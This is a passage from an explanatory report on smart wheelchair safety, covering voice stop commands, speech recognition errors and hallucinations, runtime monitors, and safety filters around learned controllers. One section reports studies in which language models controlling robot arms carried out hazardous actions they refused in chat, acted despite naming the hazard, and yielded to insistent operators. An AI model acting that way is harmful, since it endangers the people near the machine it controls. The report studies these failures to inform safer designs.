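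Kim and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used only the encoder of a transcription model, averaged its numerical output over the recording, and compared the result with the average for 40 recordings of the keyword. This resembles the template matching of the 1970s, except that the numbers come from a network trained on a large amount of speech.

### Delay, missed commands and false alarms

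Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial transcription services in September 2025. The median delay for one utterance ranged from 1.6 seconds for the fastest service to 13 seconds for the slowest. At those delays, a chair moving at one metre per second would travel between 1.6 and 13 metres before it began to brake. These services run on remote servers, so a model on the chair could respond sooner.

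Keyword detectors can be much faster, but a small model does not guarantee a short delay. *Lumename* (2025) describes a wearable device that alerts people with hearing loss when somebody says a keyword. In ten trials, the alert came an average of 0.9 seconds after the spoken word.

Missed commands and false alarms both depend on the detector's threshold, so each rate means little without the other. When Saladukha and colleagues set every version of their detector to one false alarm in ten hours, the versions missed between 5.5 and 8.8 percent of the keywords in recordings from smart speaker users. Kim and colleagues' method missed the phrase "Hey Snips" 4.5 percent of the time, at about one false alarm every two hours. It did worse on single English words, missing 12 percent with one transcription model and 19 percent with another, even though the threshold let through about 1 percent of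 other words. A short word probably gives the detector less information than a phrase does.

| System | Delay | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saladukha and colleagues, smart speaker keyword | New estimate every 0.01 s | 5.5–8.8% | 0.1 an hour |
| Kim and colleagues, "Hey Snips" | New estimate every 0.1 s | 4.5% | 0.47 an hour |
| Kim and colleagues, single words | Not measured | 12–19% | About 1% of other words |
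| *Lumename*, one keyword | 0.9 s in total | 10% | 6.7% of one-second clips |
| Alsayegh and Masood, transcription of impaired speech | 1.6–13 s | 1–69% of words wrong | Not measured |

The units in the last column matter a lot. A detector that wrongly responds to 6.7 percent of one-second clips would go off about 240 times in an hour of continuous sound of the same kind.

Even the hourly false-alarm rates are too optimistic for a wheelchair. Makers of smart speakers choose phrases that people rarely say by accident, whereas "stop" is an ordinary word. If a companion says "let's stop at the bakery", the detector correctly recognises the word and the chair brakes unnecessarily. A rarer command would avoid this, though a frightened rider may still shout "stop".

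Background noise raises the miss rate steeply. Saladukha and colleagues played keywords in a laboratory against sounds such as street noise and a vacuum cleaner. With a single microphone, the detector missed 27 percent of keywords 10 decibels quieter than the noise and 71 percent of those 15 decibels quieter. A noise canceller with three microphones reduced these figures to 0.1 and 2.8 percent.

The canceller treats whatever it picked up more than a second earlier as noise and suppresses sound from that direction. If the rider has been chatting and then shouts "stop", the canceller may suppress the shout. On the users' recordings, the detector missed 8.8 percent of keywords with the cancelled signal alone, compared with 7.5 percent with a plain microphone. It missed only 5.5 percent when it used both signals, so a wheelchair should use both.

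*Real-time voice-controlled human machine interface system for wheelchairs implementation using Raspberry Pi* (Mnassri, Nasri and colleagues, 2024) reports 100 percent recognition in noise for ten Arabic commands, using recordings of 20 speakers. However, the speech in the test was 5 decibels louder than the noise, and a rider with a weak voice beside a busy road may be quieter than the traffic. The wheelchair stops automatically when an ultrasonic sensor detects an obstacle, but in a critical situation the rider shuts it down by voice command.

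Transcription models also do much worse on everyday speech than on audiobooks. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) measured an error rate for Whisper's large model of 3.5 percent on read English, 31.8 percent on real Malaysian speech, and 34.5 percent on speech mixed with noise. Most of the increase therefore came from the everyday speech itself, in which Malaysians often switch languages within a sentence.

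### Riders with impaired speech

Many people who can't use a joystick also have dysarthria, a speech disorder that results from poor control of the muscles used for speaking. Common causes are cerebral palsy, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Alsayegh and Masood tested speech recognition services on 732 recorded utterances from eight people with dysarthria. Depending on the service, the word error rate was 1 to 8 percent for mild dysarthria, 18 to 32 percent for moderate, and 52 to 69 percent for severe.

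These averages combine very different outcomes. For the four speakers with severe dysarthria, the services transcribed 10 percent of utterances perfectly and got 28 percent completely wrong. One service sometimes produced fluent text in a different language, and another once turned an eight-word sentence into about 4,000 words. Alsayegh and Masood left out utterances of fewer than three words, including "stop", so their results do not measure how often a rider's stop command would fail.

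Training a speech model further on one person's voice makes it much more accurate for that person. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, trained Whisper's large model on a few hundred recordings of his own speech, which lowered its word error rate on 100 new utterances from 30 to 12 percent (Condado and Lobo, 2026, *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*). The model runs on the user's own equipment, so it can keep working if a wheelchair loses its internet connection.

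Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, worked with a German speaker who has severe dysarthria. When the speaker read fairy tales aloud, Whisper's error rate was 128 percent (the rate can exceed 100 because added words count as errors). Training on 1.4 hours of recordings lowered the rate to 15.8 percent, and training on about 100 hours lowered it to 9.7 percent. On what the speaker said while using the system in daily life, the model trained on 1.4 hours still got 38 percent of words wrong, and it took 22.5 hours of recordings to bring this down to 16 percent.

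Adaptation thus removes most of the gap, though these speakers' error rates remain at least twice those for typical speech. People may not adapt to a voice any better than machines do. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) reports that a model for one Czech speaker did about as well as experienced listeners on isolated utterances. However, Huber and colleagues' speaker found making the recordings exhausting and needed long breaks, and a rider with ALS might have to repeat them as the disease progresses.

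Recognising one known word is easier than transcribing everything a person says. *Optimizing Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting* (Liu, Kong et al., 2024) describes a specialised detector that won a competition for detecting keywords in dysarthric speech. It missed 0.5 percent of the keywords and wrongly accepted 0.32 percent of other utterances. This is the most encouraging result for a voice stop, but with that false-acceptance rate, a chair whose microphone picked up 2,000 other utterances a day would still make about six false stops daily.

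### Words that nobody said

A transcription model can also produce words when nobody has spoken. Zolkepli gave Whisper's large model recordings without speech, and it produced words for 62 percent of 42 silent clips, 90 percent of 1,168 clips of other sounds, and 97 percent of 600 music clips.

Speech recognition models can transcribe words nobody said because their decoder predicts the next word, much like the language models behind chatbots. Clear speech largely determines that prediction, but when the sound contains little information, the decoder falls back on phrases that were common in its training text, such as "thank you for watching". Because it was trained to write fluent text, it is poor at leaving a transcript blank.

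Measured rates of invented text vary with the recordings and with what counts as an invented word. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper invented text for 87 percent of clips without speech, and that adjusting the model's internal signals reduced this to 27 percent. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a rate of 40 percent for the same model. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer models produced text for 25 to 29 percent of noise recordings, compared with 4.5 percent for a model designed to avoid this. Invented phrases are much rarer when a recording contains speech. A 2024 study found them in about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts, more often when the speaker made long pauses.

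An invented "thank you for watching" has no effect on a wheelchair that responds only to driving commands, but an invented sentence containing "go" or "right" could start the chair moving. Nolan's 1998 design stops a moving chair when it can't recognise a sound. This works because a template recogniser can reject a poor match. A transcription model may instead turn a slurred "stop" into a fluent sentence about something else, with no indication that recognition has failed.

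The designer could treat any text that isn't a valid command as a failure and stop the chair. But if the transcription model keeps turning traffic noise into words, the chair will keep stopping. A separate voice activity detector, which only detects whether someone is speaking, can filter out much of this noise before it reaches the transcription model.

Training a speech model to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real commands. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on recordings without speech. It produced words for 9 percent of the non-speech clips, but it recovered only 41 percent of short phrases spoken by synthetic voices, compared with 70 percent for Whisper's large model. It also transcribed none of the speech in 58 percent of clips with repeated speech, which is what a rider produces by shouting "stop, stop, stop."

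Zolkepli got better results by training Whisper on recordings without speech and on synthetic voices speaking the phrases it tends to invent. The best version produced words for 2.4 percent of the silent clips and recognized 83 percent of the short phrases. But it still produced words for 48 percent of real recordings without voices.

### How 83.6 percent accuracy can hide 41 missed stops

Bakouri, Alsehaimi and colleagues (2022), in *Steering a Robotic Wheelchair Based on Voice Recognition System*, built a wheelchair that responds to five English words: "yes" for forward, "no" for backward, "left", "right" and "stop". Ten native Arabic speakers recorded 2,000 utterances, and the researchers made 2,000 more by altering the recordings, such as by changing the pitch or speed or adding noise. The researchers do not report that any of the speakers had impaired speech. They trained a neural network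 on 80 percent of the 4,000 utterances and tested it on the rest, so versions of the same recording could be in both sets.

The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 87.2 percent, which is the figure for "yes". For "stop", the accuracy was 83.6 percent, but the network recognised only 59 of every 100 spoken stops. Both figures are correct because accuracy also counts the other words that the network correctly did not take for "stop". With 100 utterances of each word, there were 359 of these:

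accuracy for "stop" = (59 + 359) / 500 = 83.6 percent

A program that never recognised "stop" at all would score 80 percent on this measure.

The other 41 stops became driving commands, because the network always had to choose one of the five words. The paper's table of errors shows that it classified 8 as "yes", 9 as "no", 13 as "left" and 11 as "right". Bakouri and colleagues list the 59 percent in a table but do not discuss missed stops separately, and their conclusion that wrong predictions are very unlikely contradicts their own figures.

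They also consider the response time of about 0.5 seconds sufficient to avoid accidents. At its speed of about 1 kilometre per hour, the chair travels only 14 centimetres in that time, but a fast response does not help when the network picks the wrong word. The chair has an emergency button. *Development of Voice Control Algorithm for Robotic Wheelchair* (Bakouri, 2022), a companion paper with the same number of speakers and recordings, gives the accuracy as 98.2 percent in the summary but about 82.6 percent in the results.

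*The State-of-the-Art in Autonomous Wheelchairs Controlled through Natural Language* (Williams and Scheutz, 2017) reviewed 24 projects and found that most had done only limited evaluations, with little or no evidence that the intended users could use the chairs in daily life.

### Language models that control robots

A language model could help with requests that contain no command word. If a rider says "hang on, my sleeve is caught", a keyword detector for "stop" does nothing, while a language model can work out that the chair should not move. Recent tests provide some evidence about whether it would then halt the machine, although they used robot arms instead of wheelchairs.

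*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73 percent of requests when a user asked in text for instructions, but only 18 to 25 percent when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18 percent of 612 trials in which they set the position of the gripper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes the software used for these tests, reports that no model refused the burner task or two similar ones more than 5 percent of the time.

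*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous scenes. In one task, the user asks the robot to move a knife, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. The 11,480 episodes covered six models and included harmless versions of the tasks for comparison. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent when the models controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from three models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2 to 80 percent. The two OpenAI models stayed at or below 10 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 percent.

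The two studies disagree about the leading closed models. Scoring may explain part of this, since Sun and colleagues counted refusals, while Alt counted hazardous actions that the robot carried out. A model that attempts a dangerous action but fails to complete it would do badly only on the first measure. The tasks and the information given to the models also differed. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, a model's good behaviour in chat is not enough evidence to let it control a machine.

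In many of these failures, the model recognized the hazard and acted anyway. In 73 percent of Alt's unsafe episodes, it had pointed out the hazard before it acted. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.1 read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 trials and still tried to pour in 18 of them. In other cases the model misunderstood the scene, for example by describing a doll as a bag.

Further training can reduce unsafe actions. In *HazardArena* (2026), a real robot arm completed 39.6 percent of hazardous tasks before its model was trained to refuse them and 0.4 percent afterwards. Its success on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 46 and 47 percent. The test covered only five groups of tasks, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of hazards.

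A model can also recognise a danger but react too late, and these studies barely measured that delay. The models controlled the arm in turns, receiving new images after each command. An arm can wait between turns, but a wheelchair on a slope may keep rolling. If a model takes three seconds to decide what to do next, a chair moving at one metre per second travels three metres before the model can respond to somebody stepping in front of it.

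The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that only 12 of 214 refusals on the real robot came in the middle of a task. In 11 of these 12, the hazard was visible in the first image. The models seem to check for danger at the start and rarely again, but hazards often appear partway through a wheelchair trip. Neither study had a person call "stop" while the arm was moving. Researchers could easily test this by giving the command at random moments and measuring how long the arm takes to stop.

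Alt also found that models gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. A language model on a wheelchair should therefore be able to request a stop but not to cancel one. Otherwise a bystander who says "it's fine, keep going" might override the rider.

### Voice as an additional stop

An unreliable voice stop can still be useful if the rider has another way to stop the chair. Suppose a head switch fails in 1 of 100 urgent attempts and the voice detector misses 1 of 10 commands. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 1,000 attempts. But they may not be, because a spasm that keeps the rider from reaching the switch can also distort the voice. If the detector misses half the commands given when the switch fails, both fail once in 200 attempts, which is still half as often as the switch alone.

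The drawback is false stops. At the hourly rates that Saladukha and Kim measured, a chair used for eight hours a day would make one to four of them daily, plus those caused by people saying "stop" to somebody else. Slowing down first, instead of braking fully, would make most of these tolerable.

Voice is much harder to justify as the only stop. Even the best result on the smart speaker recordings, a 5.5 percent miss rate, would mean almost three missed stops a day for a rider who gives 50 stop commands. No speech model can help a rider who is choking and can't call out, or one whose microphone has broken.

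If a designer does include a voice stop, a small keyword detector on the chair, adapted to the rider's voice and with its own connection to the brakes, is a better choice than a transcription service or a language model. A rider who can stop the chair only by voice also needs a chair that moves slowly and has sensors that can trigger the brakes without a command.

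## How can a simple controller keep a learned one safe?

A wheelchair that uses sensors to brake automatically needs a rule for when to brake. It must brake early enough to avoid hitting an obstacle, but not so early that it can't get through a door. The system only has to check, many times a second, whether the chair can still stop in time, and doesn't need to evaluate whether a learned controller has chosen a good route.

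*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind that F-16 fighter jets have carried since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It would work the same way if a neural network were flying the jet, because its calculation uses only the aircraft's motion and the terrain.

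### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. A capable controller that nobody has proved safe does the normal driving. A runtime monitor, a simpler program that has been checked, examines that controller's commands and switches to a simple fallback controller when a command would be unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback does not need the same abilities as the main controller. On a wheelchair, the learned controller might navigate a crowded airport while the fallback can only brake, so the fallback stays small enough to verify.

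Hobbs and colleagues note that a manufacturer can change the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. They also warn that the main controller must still be trustworthy to some degree. Suppose a learned controller gives one command an hour that would cause a collision, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of these. The chair then collides about once in 10,000 hours. If an update makes the controller give ten such commands an hour, the chair collides about once in 1,000 hours.

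The monitor has to look ahead, because a machine can be certain to crash before it has touched anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. On a wheelchair that checks its commands every tenth of a second, the switching rule could work like this:

1. The monitor reads the chair's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle, using sensors that the learned controller cannot influence.
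2. It calculates where the chair would be at the next check, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out the learned controller's command.
3. It calculates how far the fallback would need to stop the chair from there, including the delay before the brakes act.
4. If there is enough room, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the fallback brakes immediately.
5. The fallback stays in control until a separate condition for release is met.

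Suppose the chair is moving at 1 metre per second, 85 centimetres from a wall. Its brakes act after 0.2 seconds and slow it by 1 metre per second squared, and a monitor checks the learned controller's commands every 0.1 seconds. If the learned controller commands a steady speed, the chair will be 75 centimetres from the wall at the next check and will need 70 to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If it commands an increase to 1.1 metres per second, the chair will need about 83 centimetres and have only 74.5, so the fallback brakes. If the chair keeps its speed, the fallback brakes at the next check, and the chair stops 5 centimetres from the wall. A monitor that considered only the present position would wait another 0.1 seconds, and the chair would hit the wall.

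The last step matters because a stationary chair needs no distance to stop, so a chair that has stopped in front of the wall counts as safe. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger has passed. An unlatched monitor would let the learned controller drive forward again, and the chair would creep towards the wall in jerks. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until, for example, the path has been clear for two seconds or the rider has given a new command.

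*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tests such a system on a small rover that a neural network steers along a corridor. The monitor uses only lidar, which needs no learned component to measure distance. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor first limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the speed and the rover finished the course.

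The network and the monitor run on the same chip, in two sections that a separate program keeps isolated. The isolation protects the monitor from a crash or an attack on the network's side, but a chip failure disables both. The monitor's side also runs Linux and a large robotics software package that the researchers sometimes found unpredictable. On a wheelchair, this design would still need an external watchdog and spring brakes.

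A monitor must intervene before the system reaches a state from which its fallback could not recover, so a weak fallback restricts the learned controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with several fallback controllers and a rule for switching safely between them. A wheelchair could similarly have one fallback for level floors and another for ramps.

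### SAMS: calculating the area a braking vehicle will cover

A chair that brakes in a curve also swings its footrests and rear corners sideways, so checking only the distance straight ahead is not enough to prevent a collision. Researchers in Bremen solved this problem for driverless vehicles in the SAMS project (Safety Component for Autonomous Mobile Systems). *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (Täubig, Frese and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that calculates the whole area a vehicle may cover before it stops. For a vehicle with a simple outline, this takes less than 0.3 milliseconds.

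The program first estimates the braking distance from a test drive. The installer drives the vehicle in a straight line, brakes, and measures how far it rolls. One measurement at top speed is enough, though the researchers recommend two. For a turning vehicle, the program finds the straight-line speed that would give the same kinetic energy and derives the braking motion from that. This works even when the vehicle turns on the spot and has no braking distance in the usual sense.

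Next, the program moves the vehicle's outline along the braking path, which it treats as a circular arc. A chair moving at 1 metre per second and turning at 0.5 radians per second follows a circle of radius 2 metres. If it needs 70 centimetres to stop, it turns another 20 degrees while braking. The program encloses all these positions in one outline, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them, and adds a small buffer.

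The wheel sensors are never exact, so the program works with a range of speeds. If each sensor may be wrong by up to 2 percent and the wheels are half a metre apart, a chair that seems to drive straight at 1 metre per second may be turning at up to 0.08 radians per second in either direction. The program calculates the area for each extreme combination of wheel speeds and joins these areas into one safety zone.

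A laser scanner (a two-dimensional lidar) then monitors this zone. The program converts the zone into a list of minimum distances, one for each direction of the scan. If any measured distance is shorter than the minimum for that direction, something is inside the zone and the vehicle has to stop.

The researchers proved much of this program correct with Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks the steps of a human-written proof against a small set of logical rules. They verified 29 of the program's 39 functions this way. The main result is that the calculated zone always contains the area the vehicle covers under the braking model. They derived the braking formula on paper from physical assumptions. They tested the conversion into laser distances and the main function that connects all the steps, and proved both correct on paper. Because the Isabelle proofs treat numbers as exact, the team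 tested separately for rounding errors and for numbers too large for the computer.

Formal proof also exposed mistakes that a reviewer could easily miss. Frese, Hausmann and colleagues (2009) found in *The Importance of Being Formal* that their definition of the inside of a polygon turned a shape with two corners into an infinitely long line. If such a shape described free space, the vehicle could treat occupied floor as clear. Walter, Täubig and Lüth report in *Experiences in Applying Formal Verification in Robotics* that their first formula for speeds above the highest measured one was not cautious enough for the proof to work, so they replaced it.

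TÜV Süd, a German certification company, confirmed that the team had developed the software to the requirements of SIL 3, the second-highest safety integrity level. The company had no safety objections to using the software to calculate such zones. The confirmation did not cover a complete vehicle, so whoever builds one must still show that the scanner, computer and brakes work together correctly. The whole effort took about 30 person-months. Two experienced project managers from industry estimated 12 and 87 person-months for conventional development. This suggests that formal proof need not take much more work, though two estimates are very little evidence.

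The program considers only where obstacles are now and does not predict their movement. Täubig and colleagues justify this with the working assumption that nobody in a factory deliberately steps in front of a moving vehicle. The assumption is much less plausible in an airport or a hospital corridor. The system would still brake for a person who walks into the zone, which would lower the speed of any impact, but it does not guarantee that the vehicle stops before reaching them.

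### A limit that tightens near the wall

The SAMS check has only two results: the vehicle may continue or it must stop. A control barrier function restricts the machine gradually. For a chair approaching a wall, it can be written as:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking available. The last term is the distance the chair needs to stop if it brakes immediately, so h is the distance left over. If h is zero, only full braking prevents a collision, and if h is negative, a collision is unavoidable.

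The controller must keep h from shrinking too quickly. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the number α. If u is the chair's acceleration, with negative values for braking, d falls by v every second and v changes by u every second. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives:

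u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With d = 1.25 metres, v = 1 metre per second, a = 1 metre per second squared and α = 1 per second, h is 0.75 metres and u must be at most −0.25, so the chair must brake at 0.25 metres per second squared or harder. The table gives the limit at other distances for the same speed.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s² |
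| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0 (the chair may keep its speed) |
| 1.25 m | 0.75 m | −0.25 m/s² |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.0 m/s² (full braking) |

A program that enforces such a limit is a safety filter. If the learned controller's command is within the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it usually substitutes the closest permitted command. If the learned controller keeps commanding full speed, the chair in this example begins to slow down 1.5 metres from the wall and never brakes harder than about half its full strength. A Simplex monitor would let the chair continue at full speed until half a metre from the wall and then brake fully, which is worse for a rider with weak trunk muscles.

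A larger α makes the filter intervene later. At 1.25 metres, an α of 2 would still let the chair accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared, while an α of 0.5 would make it brake at 0.625 metres per second squared.

Researchers disagree about how smooth such filters are. Hobbs and colleagues write that barrier filters avoid the abrupt back-and-forth switching of Simplex systems, while Jäger and colleagues list this chattering as a drawback of safety filters. Both could be right, because the limit depends on h divided by v, so an error in the measured distance has more effect at low speed. If the reading jumps by 10 centimetres, the limit changes by only 0.1 metres per second squared at 1 metre per second, but by 1 metre per second squared at 0.1 metres per second. With noisy sensors, a chair moving slowly up to a table could therefore jerk even though the mathematical rule is smooth.

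### Glass doors, stairs and people

These guarantees hold only if the sensors detect the obstacle, the brakes work as the model predicts, and the fallback leaves the machine in a safe state. Proving the program correct does not show that any of these conditions holds.

A glass door can violate the first one. Laser light may pass through clear glass, so the scanner may measure the distance to a wall 5 metres away instead of the door 1 metre away. At 1 metre per second, the barrier filter then calculates an h of 4.5 metres and lets the chair accelerate into the glass. SAMS has the same weakness because its guarantee assumes every scanner reading is correct to within a known error. An ultrasonic sensor can help because sound reflects from glass. The monitor should use the shorter of the two distances.

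A level scanner can't detect a descending staircase either, so the chair also needs a sensor aimed at the floor, and the monitor should treat any floor it has not checked as a drop. If the sensor reaches 1 metre ahead, d is never more than 1 metre. With the values used above, the filter then limits the chair's cruising speed to 0.73 metres per second, or 2.6 kilometres per hour. This is close to the limit of 3 kilometres per hour that Favey and colleagues chose for their drop-off sensor, which has a similar range.

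People are harder to avoid than walls because they move while the chair is braking. A chair that brakes fully from 1 metre per second takes one second and half a metre to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in that time, so the chair has to start braking when they are 1.9 metres apart, compared with half a metre for a wall. A designer can add the person's speed to the calculation, but Täubig and colleagues note that this requires an agreed maximum speed, because otherwise the vehicle would stop too often. If somebody steps out of a doorway half a metre in front of the moving chair, there isn't enough room to brake safely, and the only protection is to drive slowly past doorways.

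The brakes can also differ from the model. SAMS assumes that they work equally well everywhere, which is not true on a slope. In the earlier example, a descent of 6 degrees reduced the chair's braking from 1.5 to about 0.47 metres per second squared. If the chair is moving at 1.5 metres per second, 1.5 metres from a wall, a filter that uses the level-ground value calculates that it can stop with 75 centimetres to spare. On the slope, the chair needs about 2.4 metres to stop and will hit the wall. The monitor should therefore measure the slope, or always assume the steepest one on which the chair may drive.

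A stationary chair satisfies the barrier condition for a wall, but even a perfect stop can leave the rider in danger on a road crossing. Aircraft designers cannot use a stop as the fallback, so Hobbs and colleagues describe alternatives such as circling in a safe area. On the crossing, the equivalent fallback is the slow drive to the kerb, and the monitor then has to check that this path stays clear.

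### Too many stops

A cautious monitor can make the chair so annoying that people switch the protection off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The developers therefore ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions, which helped pilots accept the system. They considered an intervention acceptable if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A wheelchair needs a much smaller margin indoors. At 1 metre per second, with the delay and braking from the switching example, a 1.5-second margin would make it brake 2.2 metres from every wall.

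Safety margins are a particular problem at doorways. A fixed side margin of 10 centimetres would have stopped the NavChair from passing through an 81-centimetre doorway. Walter and colleagues also give the example of a robot whose safety zones are too large for it to pass through doors. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones of their rover small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. That was reasonable for a slow rover, but it reduced the protection at the sides.

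One remedy is a zone that changes size with speed. According to Frese and colleagues, industrial vehicles usually had a few fixed zones, each covering many speeds and too large for most of them. The chair in the earlier stopping-distance example needed 1.05 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, but it would need only 9 centimetres from 0.3 metres per second. A fixed zone sized for the higher speed would stop the chair a metre from a table, while an adaptive zone would let it move slowly up to the table.

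Even an adaptive zone is larger than necessary. Täubig and colleagues compared theirs with a physical simulation and found that, in straight driving, its area was up to 39 percent too large with one braking measurement, 12 percent with two and 1 percent with nine. In curves, the rubber-band outline includes floor on the inside of the bend that the vehicle never touches, which could cause a chair to be stopped as it turns sharply around a door frame. The researchers suggest dividing the path into shorter pieces and calculating a zone for each.

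Another remedy is to steer before braking. SAMS can only stop the vehicle, so a chair heading for the edge of a door frame would stop and stay there until somebody corrected its direction. A barrier filter that can change both speed and steering calculates the smallest change that keeps the chair safe, which may be a slight turn towards the middle of the doorway. The monitor must then check the new path as carefully as the old one, because on a narrow pavement a small turn away from a pedestrian could take the chair over the kerb. In that case, braking would be better.

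### Filters around vision-language-action models

Researchers have recently put safety filters around vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into robot movements. Three studies tested such filters with the same model, π0.5, on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to carry out tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet while avoiding an object near its path. None of the filters required retraining the model.

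*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced these test scenes and a filter called AEGIS. A second AI model names the object the arm is most likely to hit, and the software locates it with a depth camera and encloses it in an ellipsoid. A barrier function then keeps that ellipsoid apart from another around the gripper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended this method to cover the wrist and forearm and to track the object as it moves. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presented a method that maps all occupied space around the arm and protects the whole arm and anything it is holding.

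| Study | Obstacles | Runs with a collision, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Stationary | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Stationary | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

The studies define collisions differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. Agarwal counted anything that moved the object by more than a millimetre as a collision. Counting only recorded contacts lowered the rate from 53.9 to 13.2 percent. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested AEGIS under their own rules and found about three times as many collisions as with their filter. But the share of tasks completed without a collision was about the same, at 54 percent with AEGIS and 52 percent with their filter.

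Caution did not always reduce task success. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered arm often knocks over an object that then blocks the target, so avoiding the collision also helps the task. In other cases, the arm gets stuck. In Agarwal's stationary scenes, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the object but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 percent. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) suggests this happens because the filter can block a dangerous movement but cannot plan a better route. The filter can also push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, where Hu and colleagues saw it behave erratically. A wheelchair that a filter has pushed to the edge of a corridor could have the same problem.

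Hu and colleagues prove that their filter prevents every collision between the gripper and the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The arm still collided in almost a third of the runs, which they attribute mainly to errors in identifying and locating the obstacle. But better perception would not prevent all collisions. In Agarwal's test with the largest lasting displacement of the object, the arm collided in 22.4 percent of runs with camera tracking and in 18.4 percent when the filter received the object's exact shape and position. This may be partly because the filter only approximates how the arm moves and does not cover the elbow and upper arm.

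Agarwal's filter also has a dangerous default. If it finds no command that meets all the conditions, it carries out the model's original command. A wheelchair filter should brake in this case, because the danger is usually greatest when there is no safe command.

The evidence from physical robots is still thin. In Agarwal's tests on a small real arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, but it completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without. Wilkinson and colleagues' arm completed two tasks in one continuous trial while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and the barrier value stayed positive throughout. They note that an obstacle can move too fast for the map to keep up or the arm to get out of the way. A pedestrian is almost 30 times as fast as the objects in Agarwal's simulation, which moved at 5 centimetres per second.

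Some of these filters also depend on AI. In 6 of Agarwal's 624 runs with the same test set-up, the model that identifies the hazard chose the wrong object, so the filter protected something else. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains the filter itself to follow safety instructions in ordinary language. These filters worked more reliably when they received the exact state of the scene than when they relied on camera images. With camera images, collisions remained frequent in some tasks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, where a learned component and a simpler safety component work together.

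A robot arm has to touch some objects and avoid others, so its filter has to distinguish between them. A wheelchair rarely needs to touch anything, so its monitor can treat every surface in its path as an obstacle without identifying it. The exceptions, such as a swing door that the rider pushes open with the footrests, need a separate mode with a very low speed and a limit on the motor force.

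## What have trials and daily service of smart wheelchairs shown?

Researchers have put people in smart wheelchairs and counted the collisions, because a proof about braking distances can't show whether a rider gets through a doorway more safely with a computer's help. These counts need a baseline, since people also have accidents in ordinary powered wheelchairs.

### How ordinary powered wheelchairs injure people

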